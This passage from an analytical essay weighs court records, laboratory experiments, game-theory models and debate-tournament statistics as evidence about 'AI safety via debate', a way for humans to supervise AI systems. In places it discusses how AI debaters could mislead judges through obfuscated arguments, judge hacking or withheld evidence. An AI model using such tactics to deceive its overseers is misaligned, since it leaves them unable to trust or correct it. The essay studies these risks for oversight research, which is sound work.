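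Verdicts depend heavily on the evidence. In a subset of the Kalven and Zeisel trials, the judge and jury agreed in 91 per cent of the cases that the judge called clear, but in only 59 per cent of the close ones. Clear evidence may therefore account for many of the courts' successes. But lawyers help to find the evidence and choose what to present, so researchers can't use agreement rates to separate the lawyer's influence from that of the evidence. They would need to change the lawyer and keep everything else the same.

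### Public defenders in Philadelphia

Philadelphia came close to running an experiment on the effect of the lawyer. From April 1993, a clerk assigned every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to the public defender's office, and judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) compared case outcomes for 3,157 people charged between 1994 and 2005. Anderson had once worked in another unit of the defender organisation, but the clerk's rotation left little room for anyone to choose easier cases, and the two groups of defendants had similar ages, criminal records and neighbourhoods.

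Many defendants changed lawyers after the assignment. Some hired their own, and the public defenders had to give up some cases, for instance those in which they had previously represented a witness. At the formal arraignment, an early hearing, 59 per cent of those assigned to public defenders still had one, compared with 16 per cent of the rest. The assignment changed the type of lawyer for about 44 in every hundred defendants. Anderson and Heaton compared the groups as first assigned and scaled up the difference, because comparing people by the lawyer they ended up with would bring back the bias that the rotation had removed.

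Courts gave life sentences to 26.2 per cent of the defendants first assigned to appointed lawyers and 19.5 per cent of those first assigned to public defenders, a gap of 6.7 points. Dividing that gap by 0.44 gives a reduction of about 15 points. After adjusting for the charges, criminal record and other characteristics, Anderson and Heaton put the reduction at 16 points, or 62 per cent. They estimate that having a public defender also cut the expected time in prison by 24 per cent, or about two and a half years.

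The effect on murder convictions is less certain. The adjusted estimate is a fall of 11 percentage points from 56.5 per cent, a relative fall of 19 per cent. Without the adjustments, the fall is five points, which could easily be due to chance.

About 80 per cent of defendants in each group were convicted of some charge, by verdict or by plea. Public defenders' clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, and Anderson and Heaton suggest that many of them avoided a murder conviction by accepting a lesser charge. Part of the benefit therefore came from negotiation with the prosecutor. Public defenders also lost a smaller share of the cases they took to trial, but that could be because they argued better or because they were better at choosing which cases to try.

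A smaller comparison looks at defendants charged with the same crime. In 89 cases with two defendants, one had a public defender and the other an appointed lawyer. Courts acquitted 25 of the public defenders' clients of all charges, and 16 of the others. This suggests that public defenders did better, though two people charged over the same killing may have played different parts in it, and the comparison uses the lawyers defendants ended up with rather than the ones first assigned.

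Money and preparation probably explain much of the difference. An appointed lawyer received a flat $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial, or $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court. In federal murder cases where prosecutors could have sought the death penalty but didn't, defense lawyers spent a median of 436 hours. For that many hours, $2,000 comes to less than $5 an hour. The public defenders had salaries, worked in pairs with an investigator, and could hire expert witnesses without first asking a judge for the money. Philadelphia may be an extreme case. Anderson and Heaton cite a study of federal courts, which pay appointed lawyers by the hour. In that study, public defenders reduced expected sentences by 16 per cent, compared with 31 per cent in Philadelphia.

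Anderson and Heaton couldn't tell whether the better lawyers saved innocent people from prison or helped murderers escape a murder conviction. But the rotation should have put about the same proportion of murderers in each group. If one group received many more life sentences, something other than the facts of the crimes affected the outcome, most likely the lawyer.

### Which wrongful convictions count against AI debate

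Many convictions involve no contest between advocates. Gross and colleagues report that about 95 per cent of American felony convictions come from plea bargains, in hearings where nobody presents evidence. In Harris County, Texas, scores of people pleaded guilty to drug possession before a laboratory tested what they were carrying and found no illegal drugs. Nearly 140 defendants there were exonerated over four years. These cases show a serious fault in American justice, but they provide little evidence about whether a judge who hears both sides can find the truth. That reasoning doesn't apply to the 4.1 per cent estimate, because almost all death sentences follow a jury trial.

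Trials go wrong for various reasons, some more relevant to AI debate than others. By April 2026, the registry had recorded 97 exonerations for 2025, its lowest total in an annual report since 2013. Levy's *False or misleading forensic evidence remains a major factor* (2026), a post on a blog about wrongful convictions, quotes extracts from the registry's report. They show that 40 per cent of the cases involved false or misleading forensic evidence, and that in 32 per cent no crime had taken place. A companion post, *Putting the spotlight on 'Official misconduct'* (2026), reports that the registry found misconduct by police, prosecutors or other officials in 70 of the 97 cases. In 55 cases, officials had failed to disclose evidence that would have helped the defence.

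The figure for misconduct was similar in 2024, at 71 per cent. MSUToday (2025), the news site of Michigan State University, also lists perjury or false accusations in 72 per cent of that year's cases, mistaken identification by a witness in 26 per cent and false confessions in 15 per cent. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) adds an inadequate legal defence in 33 per cent. One case can have several causes. The percentages cover only wrongful convictions that have been discovered. Proof of misconduct can help get a case reopened, so misconduct may be less common among undiscovered wrongful convictions.

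Wrongful convictions caused by withheld evidence would be a weak argument against an AI debate in which both debaters have the same documents. A defence lawyer can't use a police file that nobody handed over, but developers can give each debater everything the other has. The argument would be strong if one debater could run its own searches or experiments and withhold the results.

A court that believes a liar is a closer parallel. In 1998 a court convicted Sherman Townsend of burglary in Minneapolis, though no physical evidence linked him to the house and the people inside couldn't identify him. A man from the neighbourhood had told police he was certain he saw Townsend running away. Townsend later met the man in prison, where the man admitted that he was the burglar and had named Townsend to confuse the police. The registry lists a poor defence as another cause of the conviction, so a better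 lawyer might have exposed the lie. Still, the court accepted the lie even though Townsend had an advocate there to challenge it.

A court's error rate also depends on which errors it is trying to avoid. Suppose the invented court demanded stronger proof and convicted 80 per cent of the guilty and 10 per cent of the innocent. It would convict 10 innocent people instead of 30, but acquit 180 guilty people instead of 45. Wrong verdicts would rise from 75 to 190. The criminal standard of proof reflects a preference for convicting fewer innocent people, even if more verdicts are wrong overall. The 2018 debate game doesn't include such a preference, so an overall accuracy figure from criminal courts doesn't directly apply to it.

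A high error rate shows that adversarial procedure is at fault only if another procedure would do better on the same cases. The Netherlands, which uses inquisitorial procedure, has wrongful convictions too. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* (2026) lists 15 Dutch exonerations, with false confessions in seven, false or misleading forensic evidence in five and perjury or false accusations in four. Official misconduct appears in none. These cases show that false confessions and bad forensic evidence can also mislead inquisitorial courts, but 15 cases are too few to compare causes with any confidence. The small total doesn't show that Dutch courts are more accurate, because the number of exonerations depends on how hard people look for errors.

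Spencer's comparison of judges with juries can't show how adversarial trials differ from inquisitorial ones, because both judge and jury had sat through the same adversarial trial. Spencer (2007), in *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals*, points out that an expert observer could supply the second opinion where there is no jury. Researchers could use that method in inquisitorial courts, but they would still be comparing different cases, whereas laboratory experiments can put the same facts through both procedures. Court records also offer no good comparison with the alternatives to AI debate, which are consultancy or a person checking the system's work alone, rather than an inquisitorial trial like the Dutch one.

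Proponents of AI debate have a good answer to the Philadelphia study, because self-play gives the two debaters equal skill. If courts make many of their mistakes because one side has a better lawyer, AI debate should avoid those mistakes, as long as both debaters also get the same information and computing time.

Critics reply that equal skill doesn't help if the judge makes the mistake. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. The agreement studies give this reply some support. A trial judge and jury hear the same lawyers but reach opposite verdicts in about a fifth of cases, and in each of those cases one of them would have got the defendant's guilt wrong. Judges sometimes know things that the jury doesn't, but part of the disagreement must come from how people weigh the arguments and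 evidence, and better-matched lawyers wouldn't necessarily remove it.

More skill on both sides could even make judging harder. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which describes experiments with human debaters, warns that a judge may be unable to tell an obfuscated argument from a legitimate one that is just as long and complex. Two equally capable debaters could then present one of each. The honest debater might correctly say that the other argument must contain an error somewhere, but the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest argument.

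## Laboratory trials and economic models of competing advocates

Laboratory researchers, unlike people who study court records, can write the case themselves, so they know the facts. They can present the case to one group through opposing advocates and to another through neutral ones. Economists have used game theory to study the same comparison, working out what self-interested advocates would reveal to a judge.

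### Facts that advocates can hide but not fake

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) presents the best-known economic argument for opposing advocates. In its model, the parties know the facts and can prove them. They can withhold facts but can't invent them.

Suppose a garage has inspected a used van and scored it from 1 (a wreck) to 4 (excellent), with each score equally likely. The seller has the signed report and can show or withhold it. A buyer will pay £1,000 for each point she expects the van to have.

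With only the seller to rely on, a shrewd buyer can still work out the score:

1. A seller with a 4 shows the report, because no other choice earns as much.
2. A silent seller must therefore have a 3 or less. A seller with a 3 shows the report, so that the buyer won't suspect a 1 or a 2.
3. A seller with a 2 shows it for the same reason. Only a seller with a 1 stays silent, and the buyer knows what the silence means.

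The buyer has to know that the report exists and treat the seller's silence as a sign of a low score. A trusting buyer might instead assume that a report she hasn't seen is average, at 2.5 points. Sellers whose reports score 1 or 2 then withhold them and collect £2,500.

If a rival dealer has a copy of the report and profits when the buyer thinks less of the van, the seller still shows a 3 or a 4, and the rival shows a 1 or a 2.

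| Score | Trusting buyer pays, seller alone | Trusting buyer pays, seller and rival | Who shows the report to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2,500 | £1,000 | Rival |
| 2 | £2,500 | £2,000 | Rival |
| 3 | £3,000 | £3,000 | Seller |
| 4 | £4,000 | £4,000 | Seller |

The trusting buyer now pays the right price every time, without having to wonder why anyone might keep quiet.

The general argument works by contradiction. Suppose the judge is about to decide differently than she would if she knew all the facts. If the parties' interests are fully opposed, one of them would do better under the fully informed decision. That party can prove all the facts, so it does, and the judge doesn't make the mistaken decision. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica require that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. Adding advocates who want the same thing achieves nothing, just as two partners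 who owned the van would both hide a low score.

The argument fails if the parties can make claims that nobody can check. Without the signed report, the seller and the rival can only state a score. The seller says 4 and the rival says 1, whatever the truth, so the buyer hears the same two claims about every van and learns nothing from them. Game theorists call this cheap talk, because a false statement carries no greater penalty than a true one.

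Signed reports don't help if the rival has never seen them. When the score is 1, only the seller can prove it, and he has an incentive not to. The reports also don't help if the buyer can't read the language they are written in. An obfuscated argument combines both problems, because the opponent can't find the flaw and the judge can't find it without help.

Many real disputes fall between these extremes. A party can lie, but forging a document, for example, takes work and risks prosecution. Emons and Fluet's *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs* models an arbiter who can hear from both parties, one or neither, when each can misrepresent evidence at a cost. Each party distorts the evidence less when both testify than when it testifies alone, but the arbiter still has to allow for some distortion. Testifying also has a fixed cost, so the arbiter hears both parties only when that cost is low.

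### Competing experts and mathematics problems

*Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) reports an experiment on cheap talk with 324 university students, using problems from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. For each problem, the experimenters picked two students as experts and showed them the right answer. One expert gained 50 cents for every other student who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every student who answered wrongly. The second expert's gains and losses were reversed. The remaining students, usually eleven, knew that one expert wanted them to succeed and the other wanted them to fail, but not which was which. They had 60 seconds to choose between two answers, gaining 50 cents if they were right and losing 50 cents if they were wrong. A control group worked without experts.

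In the basic version, each expert only named an answer. Other versions added fines for lying, checks on the experts' statements, or an exchange of reasons.

| What the experts did or faced | Estimated rise in the chance of a correct answer, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Named an answer only | 14 |
| Exchanged reasons | 44 |
| 50% chance that the experimenter corrected any lie | 23 |
| The same, with a $1 fine for a lie caught this way | 46 |
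| $1 fine for every lie | 51 |
| $15 fine for every lie | 56 |

According to the abstract, competition alone improved decisions, but the evidence for this is weak. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the 14-point estimate runs from just below zero to 28, and the students in this version didn't earn reliably more than the control group. Their chance of being right rose by 37 points when both experts gave the same true answer. They seem to have assumed that experts who agreed were telling the truth, which was a good rule here because both experts lied about the same problem only twice. It would be a riskier rule in AI debate, where two copies of one system may agree because they share a mistake.

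A $1 fine made experts much more truthful, even though an expert could earn up to $5.50 by misleading eleven students. But the experimenters could fine every lie because they already knew the answers, whereas a judge of AI debaters can penalise only the lies that someone detects. The random checks are easier to copy, since developers could investigate a sample of debates at great expense and penalise any falsehoods they found.

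The exchange of reasons most resembles AI debate. Each expert had up to three turns, and could write a reason or choose one from a list of sound and unsound ones. The students then read a transcript. The expert paid to help always gave the right answer and the other expert always gave a wrong one, so the students never saw the two agree. Their chance of answering correctly still rose by 44 percentage points, without any fines or checks. A reader who can follow a mathematical explanation can test its steps, so for that reader it isn't cheap talk.

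Many students evidently couldn't follow the explanations for harder problems. A second analysis in *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) estimated what students earned per problem, counting a problem as hard if fewer than half of the control group solved it.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | $0.29 | $0.02 |
| Experts named an answer only | $0.25 | $0.13 |
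| Experts exchanged reasons | $0.45 | $0.12 |
| $1 fine for every lie | $0.44 | $0.36 |

For a student who answers every problem, average earnings of 45 cents a problem correspond to 95 per cent correct answers, and 12 cents to 62 per cent. Students did much better on easy problems when the experts gave reasons, but on hard ones they did no better than when the experts only named an answer. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasons for the hard problems were too difficult to understand, or that the experts resorted to accusing each other of lying.

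This result is a serious warning for AI debate, which is meant to help judges with questions they can't answer alone. But the experiment wasn't a strong test of debate, because the experts were untrained students with three short turns and their readers had a minute to decide. Better explanations and more time might have helped, but researchers would need to vary both to find out.

Boudreau and McCubbins also conclude that exchanging reasons closed the gap between students with higher and lower mathematics scores. The lower-scoring group did improve, from 9 cents a problem without experts to 27 cents when experts could give reasons for free. The evidence that they caught up is weaker. When experts had to pay $1 for each turn, the higher-scoring group earned 11 cents more than the lower-scoring group, almost the same as the 12-cent gap when experts only named answers. Only the 12-cent gap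 was statistically significant, but that hardly shows that exchanging reasons closed it. The lower scorers were also not especially bad at mathematics, since their group extended up to the 87th percentile nationally.

### Who looks for the evidence

The experts in these experiments received the answer, but lawyers usually have to find their evidence. Defenders of adversarial procedure often argue that partisans search harder for it than neutral investigators do.

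Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied how 104 first-year law students gathered and presented evidence. In the case they were given, a man had stabbed a friend who had knocked him down in a tavern, and the issue was whether he had acted in self-defence. The students bought facts about the case with points, which stood for a lawyer's time and effort, and each fact cost more than the last. They then chose which facts to pass on to whoever would decide the case.

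The experimenters told half the students to represent one of the two men, with pay that depended partly on the verdict. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also told each student which instructions the opposing lawyer had, and set the share of favourable facts the student found at 25, 50 or 75 per cent.

Partisans bought more facts than neutral students only when they had a weak case. When 25 per cent of the facts favoured them, they bought about 26 on average, compared with about 20 for neutral students. When the facts were balanced or favourable, the two groups did not reliably differ. When two partisans competed, the one with the weak case bought 27.5 facts and the one with the strong case bought 17. Their total of 44.5 was only slightly more than the 42.5 bought by two neutral students with the same evidence.

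Neutral students presented almost the same mixture of facts as they had found, while partisans left out nearly everything that hurt their client. When the evidence was evenly balanced, two opposing partisans cancelled each other out, and the judge would have seen an even mixture. When it was split 25 to 75, they presented a mixture of about 36 to 64, so the judge would have seen a closer case than the partisans had found. The judge would not have seen more evidence overall either, because the number of different facts presented was about the same under every arrangement.

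Lind and colleagues saw a possible benefit in the weaker side's extra effort, which helps correct the picture when an investigation happens to turn up unrepresentative facts. But the weaker side makes the same effort when the facts are representative, and then the judge underestimates a strong case. An honest AI debater with overwhelming evidence could face this problem against an opponent that searches hard for the few points in its favor.

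The worst distortion came from pairing one partisan with a neutral lawyer. Evenly balanced evidence became 60 to 40 in the partisan's favour, and a 75 to 25 advantage became 88 to 12. This suggests an honest critic may be a poor check on a determined advocate if the critic presents points for both sides.

The study has two important limits. Nobody reached a verdict, so the study measured what evidence a judge would see, not whether the judge would get the answer right. Some students had no real opponent, so the researchers paired students afterwards to work out what a judge would have seen.

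Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) offers a theory of why dividing the work between partisans can still produce more information. Suppose a city will raise a school's budget if it sees evidence only for a rise, cut it if it sees evidence only for a cut, and leave it alone if it sees both or neither. A search for either kind of evidence succeeds half the time.

The city could hire one investigator and pay her a bonus whenever the budget changes. If she searches only for evidence for a rise, the budget changes in 50 per cent of cases. If she searches for both kinds of evidence, she finds evidence for a rise alone in 25 per cent of cases and for a cut alone in another 25 per cent. The budget still changes in 50 per cent of cases, so she earns nothing extra for the second search. If she can hide what she finds, she has a reason to search for both, but when she finds both kinds she will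 suppress one to earn the bonus.

The city could instead hire one advocate for a budget increase and another for a cut, and reward each for winning and for avoiding defeat. If only the first searches for evidence, the budget rises in half of all cases. If the second searches too, it rises in a quarter of cases and falls in another quarter. The second advocate therefore has good reason to search, and if one side hides unfavourable evidence, the other can look for it.

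The argument assumes that the city can reward people only for the final decision. If it could measure how thoroughly someone had investigated, it could pay a single investigator to be thorough. AI debate starts from a similar difficulty. A judge who can't tell whether one system has searched thoroughly may still be able to tell which of two systems argued better.

Even when both sides search well, their strongest evidence may be a poor summary of what they found. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that relies on the most favourable item from each side with one that averages a neutral sample. For example, five pieces of evidence might score +9, −2, −3, −3 and −4, where positive scores favour the plaintiff and negative scores favour the defendant. Each side's strongest item, +9 and −4, together favour the plaintiff, but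 the average of all five is −0.6, which favours the defendant. In the paper's model, the parties know more than the neutral investigator, so neither procedure is always better.

*The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) presents a model in which adversarial procedure achieves any given standard of justice at a lower cost to society than inquisitorial procedure. But the parties' wealth limits what they can spend on investigation, so the state may do better to run the investigation itself. This fits the Philadelphia evidence on poorly paid defence lawyers. AI developers would likewise have to give debaters computing budgets that are large enough as well as equal.

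Partisanship can also distort an advocate's judgement. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of psychological research on lawyers, argues that playing an adversarial role shifts people's reading of the evidence towards the side they represent. Lind and colleagues noticed that partisans who faced another partisan passed on slightly more unfavourable facts, perhaps because they mistook these facts for favourable ones. An AI debater that misjudges its evidence in this way could mislead a judge unintentionally, and penalties for deliberate lies might not correct the error.

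### Biased judges

In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (1972), Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested whether opposing advocates can offset a judge's prejudice. They gave some participants a prior expectation about the case and then presented the evidence through either two opposing advocates or a single neutral one. The expectation influenced decisions less when participants heard opposing advocates.

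The result is encouraging for AI debate, since human judges will have prejudices too. But neither this experiment nor the 1973 study let the decision-maker question witnesses or direct the search for evidence, as the presiding judge does in France. Both compared partisan lawyers with neutral ones, so they tested a narrower question than whether adversarial or inquisitorial procedure works better.

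Froeb and Kobayashi explained how competition could cancel out a jury's bias in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (1996). For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability *p*, and a jury has to estimate *p*. The plaintiff wants a high estimate and the defendant a low one. Each can toss the coin in private, at a fixed cost per toss, and show the jury only the results they like. The jury naively estimates *p* as the share of heads among the results it sees, *H*/(*H* + *T*), where *H* and *T* are the numbers of heads and tails.

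One more head raises this estimate by about *T*/(*H* + *T*)², and costs the plaintiff 1/*p* tosses on average. One more tail lowers it by about *H*/(*H* + *T*)², and costs the defendant 1/(1 − *p*) tosses. Each side stops when another result would cost more than it is worth. If they have equal stakes, this happens when

*H*/*T* = *p*/(1 − *p*),

so the jury's estimate equals *p*. If *p* is 75 per cent, heads are three times as cheap to produce as tails, and the jury sees three times as many. Both sides have selected their evidence shamelessly and the jury has made no allowance for it, yet the estimate is right.

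Suppose the parties would normally show 18 heads and 6 tails, but the jury is prejudiced and starts as if it had already seen 4 tails. The defendant can save money by showing only 2 tails, and the jury's estimate stays at 75 per cent. But a stronger prejudice causes an error. If the jury starts with 10 imaginary tails, the defendant shows nothing, the plaintiff stops at about 21 heads, and the estimate falls to 68 per cent.

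Other biases don't cancel at all. If the jury counts every head as two, the same calculation gives an estimate of about 86 per cent, however cheap the tosses are. The plaintiff's evidence has more influence than it should, and the defendant can't afford to make up the difference. Judge hacking exploits biases of this kind.

Experiments on scientific evidence suggest that jurors misjudge the evidence itself. *Expert Evidence*, the psychologist Margaret Kovera's summary of her research, reports that cross-examination didn't make jurors better at noticing flaws in an expert's methods. When researchers asked opposing experts to testify, the experts pointed out the flaws, but their testimony seemed to make jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general, without helping them tell good research from bad. In an experiment with a written trial transcript, an opposing expert's testimony changed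 jurors' verdicts whether or not it addressed the first expert's methods.

That result is a problem for AI debate because the opponent found the flaw and the jurors still didn't use the information properly. A judge who distrusts both debaters equally will reject some true answers along with the false ones. Kovera also reports that jurors who enjoy thinking hard appear to understand the problem of a missing control group better than others, which is some support for selecting judges carefully.

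### What silence reveals

A judge can sometimes learn from what the parties fail to produce. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who relies on the evidence that two interested parties choose to present. It finds that relying on the parties works better, even if the lone investigator is on average as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from allocating the burden of proof, which means deciding which party loses if neither proves anything.

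In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disputes between landlords and tenants, each side is in the right in 500. Nobody can forge proof. Landlords keep good records, so a landlord who is right can prove it 90 per cent of the time, compared with only 30 per cent for a tenant who is right.

In 400 of the disputes, neither party proves anything. The tenant is right in 350 of them and the landlord in 50, because most landlords with a good case would have produced their records. An arbitrator who puts the burden of proof on landlords rules for the tenant in all 400 and makes 50 mistakes. An arbitrator who investigates alone and finds proof 60 per cent of the time, the average of the two parties' rates, also leaves 400 disputes unresolved. But the absence of proof then favours neither side, so the arbitrator has to guess and makes about 200 mistakes.

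In this simplified version, the whole advantage of opposing parties comes from their unequal ability to prove a good case. If both could prove one 60 per cent of the time, the arbitrator could learn nothing from silence about who was right, and both methods would produce 200 mistakes. Self-play makes AI debaters equally capable, so it removes this benefit, though one answer may still be easier to prove than another. For instance, a judge might reasonably be suspicious if a debater claims that a computer program works but doesn't show it running.

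Unequal information can also favour the inquisitorial approach. *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek, 2000) compared how often each procedure brought hidden facts to light. Inquisitorial procedure did better when only one party knew the hidden fact, while adversarial procedure did better when the other side had some information about it. An opponent with no information doesn't know what to ask about, so a neutral questioner may uncover more.

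### Conditions an AI debate could meet

AI developers can arrange some of the favourable conditions for debate more easily than courts can. For instance, they can give both debaters equal access to documents and searches, so that neither can hide evidence the other has never seen. They can also set rewards so that one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss, whereas lawyers have reputations and fees to consider, and both sides sometimes gain from a settlement that leaves the facts unexamined.

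Opposed rewards do not fully meet the requirement that somebody always wants the truth known, though, because the 2018 rules allow both debaters to give the same answer. If that answer is wrong, neither has an obvious reason to expose it. Training should discourage this if a debater would have won by opening with the right answer, but that depends on the system being able to produce the right answer. Assigning the debaters different answers restores the conflict but makes one of them argue for something false.

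How much a debater can prove depends on the subject. A debater can show the judge a passage in a document, a calculation or a program's output, and software can confirm that each is genuine. For a forecast or a judgement about which policy is fairer, a debater may have nothing comparable to show. The debate is then closer to cheap talk, unless the judge can evaluate the reasons independently.

The hardest condition to meet is that the judge understands the evidence. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the judge can be naive about the parties' motives but must understand what their reports mean. Debaters can help by breaking a difficult claim into smaller ones, as in the prime-number game, where the judge only had to divide 15 by 3. The students in the mathematics experiment did not have hard problems broken down for them this way. They read a few short reasons and had one minute to choose.

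## What debate tournaments reward

Unlike the students in the mathematics experiment, who had no training in persuasion, competitive debaters practise for years and learn from every decision what judges like. Critics say this has turned debating into a contest of tactics in which truth hardly matters, and that training AI systems to win debates would have the same effect. Debaters do use such tactics, most of which have a clear cause in the rules or in judges' habits. But we can learn much less from tournament win rates about whether judges can find the truth than critics might think.

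### How rules produce tactics

Policy debate rewards speaking fast because an unanswered argument counts as conceded. Many speakers reach about 300 words a minute, roughly twice the speed of conversation, according to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post by a former high-school debater. Defenders say speed allows more arguments and more nuanced ones. But the encyclopedia article *Policy debate* notes that most debaters adjust their speed to the judge's preferences. This suggests that they speak fast mainly because it wins.

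Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, hoped that any reasonably informed member of the public could walk into a round of Public Forum, a newer American debate format, and pick the winner. About fifteen years after the format began, the magazine America reported that it was still the easiest to follow, but that debaters spoke much faster than before and used far more evidence.

Judges' habits can shape debaters' tactics as much as written rules do. David Africa, who won the world's biggest debate tournament and chaired its final as a judge a year later, says debaters pick up and misuse buzzwords such as "structural reasons" because judges reward them. Speakers who give structural reasons should show that the way an institution works makes some outcome likely. Once judges associate the phrase with good arguments, debaters can gain by saying it without making such an argument. Jargon may also sway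 people who judge AI debates. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* describes a preregistered test of this with a planned 400 participants.

At the top level of American debate, judges have increasingly rewarded teams that cite particular schools of philosophy, such as postmodernism and critical theory. *OpenDebateEvidence* (2024), which describes a large collection of debaters' evidence, reports this trend and adds that debaters mostly chose an argument before looking for evidence. Almost all the evidence is truthful, but debaters may leave out important information that doesn't help them, much as the partisan law students did in Lind and colleagues' experiment.

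Debaters can also argue about how the judge should decide. NCFCA lets them persuade the judge to use any reasonable method. In policy debate, the negative team may run a "kritik", which attacks an assumption or way of thinking behind the affirmative team's case. Some kritiks ask the judge to reject the case without considering whether the policy would work. This can be legitimate, since a plan may well depend on a bad assumption, but it also gives a team that is losing the policy argument another way to win.

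Debaters are tempted to save arguments for the final speech, because nobody can answer them there. Policy debate therefore bans new arguments in the rebuttals, and judges should ignore any that appear. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), a study of debaters' beliefs, describes British Parliamentary debate, the format of the world university championships. Each side has two teams of two, who get 15 minutes to prepare without research. The last speaker on each side sums up and, according to the study's list of speaking roles, offers no new arguments.

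Fixing one problem can make another worse. Policy debate lets the affirmative team speak last by giving the negative team two speeches in a row before the first affirmative rebuttal. The affirmative then has five minutes to answer thirteen minutes of argument, which gives both teams another reason to speak fast.

### What the statistics show about judges

In a doctoral thesis in economics, *Words Matter?*, Nguyễn (2021) compared the wording of 984 speeches from major British Parliamentary tournaments with the scores judges gave them. A speech with one standard deviation more words scored about 0.26 standard deviations higher, after allowing for the speaker's language background, the topic and other factors. Between speakers in the same debate, the difference was still about 0.2 standard deviations. Each speech lasts seven minutes, so more words mostly mean faster speech. Faster speakers may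 also make more good points, so this doesn't show that judges reward speed itself.

Longer words were also associated with higher scores, and hedges such as "somewhat" with slightly lower ones. Penalizing hedges would be worrying in a judge of AI debates, since an honest debater often has to admit uncertainty. But the association between hedging and lower scores was small, at 0.07 standard deviations, and some of the hedges may have reflected weak preparation. Stock debating phrases were associated with slightly higher scores for men but not for women.

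Speaking order also makes a difference. In Nguyễn's data, the first speaker scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than the last, perhaps because all the later speakers can attack the framework the first sets out. Written debates on debate.org show a similar pattern. The side opposing the motion won 63 per cent of three-round debates, 55 per cent of four-round debates and 62 per cent of five-round debates. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) suggests that the opposing side won more because it often had the last word. The site's users, who had no tournament training, decided these debates by online vote.

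Several studies have found that judges favour particular teams:

- Henson and Dorasil (2014), in *Judging Bias in Competitive Academic Debate*, examined rounds from 2004 to 2009 at the Tournament of Champions, an American high-school event. They found bias by region and by side, but none by sex.
- Falkenstien, in *Rooting for the Home Team*, found that judges at the World Universities Debating Championships favoured teams from their own nation.
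- *The "dirty slate"* (2005), a thesis from Texas Tech University, found signs of political bias in both tournament results and surveys.

Nguyễn also analysed 39,168 scores from 4,896 judging panels at European and world championships. Panels chaired by women gave lower scores to both men and women, particularly in debates between higher-ranked teams. The tournaments assigned panels without regard to who was speaking, so the same speech would probably have received a different score from a different panel.

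Henson and Dorasil found many results that were not transitive, meaning that team A beat B and B beat C, but C beat A. Biased judging could explain some of these, and others could come from a clash of styles or a team having a bad day.

*Summary for Debaters*, an analysis of 337 British Parliamentary tournaments held from 2020 to 2024, gives a better idea of how much luck is involved. Judges rank the four teams in each debate, awarding three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last. They also score each speaker. Tournaments usually rank teams by total team points and use speaker scores only to break ties, but the analysis found that total speaker scores predicted who would win in the knockout rounds better than team points did (*p* = 0.000015).

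At the last seven world championships studied, the lowest-ranked teams with 18 points advanced through only one knockout round in total, while the highest-ranked teams with 17 points advanced through 11, although they ranked lower. A single close decision can make a one-point difference. In simulations of a large championship with no judging bias, one kind of strong team missed the knockout stage in more than 40 per cent of the cases where it deserved to qualify.

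These figures show that tournament judges are inconsistent and have some biases, but they only compare judges with each other. They therefore do not show whether a fast speaker who wins in both the early rounds and the knockouts is consistently right or just good at pleasing judges. Developers of AI debate could reduce the role of luck by using several judges, but this would not reduce the effect of a preference that all the judges share.

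### Why an even win rate proves little

Even if judges always picked the side that was right, teams supporting the motion could win half of all debates. Suppose a tournament has ten motions, five true and five false, each debated in 20 rooms. Supporting teams would win all 100 debates on the true motions and lose all 100 on the false ones. A win rate of half therefore doesn't show that judges can't tell which side is right.

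| | Wins for the motion: each true motion | Wins for the motion: each false motion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who always find the truth | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 100 of 200 |
| Judges who toss a coin | About 10 of 20 | About 10 of 20 | About 100 of 200 |

The results for each motion distinguish these judges, but the overall win rate doesn't. The critic would therefore need to show that individual motions split evenly.

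Many motions probably do come close to an even split of wins, because the organisers want them to. Schwardmann and colleagues report that the chief adjudicators, usually highly regarded former champions or judges, try to choose motions with reasonable arguments on both sides. If one side nearly always won, the motion would be unfair to the teams assigned to the other. An even split therefore shows that the organisers balanced the motion, not that judges failed to find the truth. Many motions also concern what a government ought to do, where there may be no agreed answer to find.

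Tournament judges also answer a different question from the one judges answer in AI debate. Nguyễn describes the ideal judge as an informed global citizen who weighs what the teams said without adding expert knowledge or personal opinions. A judge who thinks the motion is wrong should still vote for its supporters if they argued better. That vote isn't a mistake about the motion, because the judge never claimed the motion was right.

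A policy team could win on both sides of the same resolution and be right each time, because each affirmative team defends its own plan. The team might defend a good plan in one round and attack a bad one in the next. Its wins are therefore weaker evidence that skill beats truth than they may seem.

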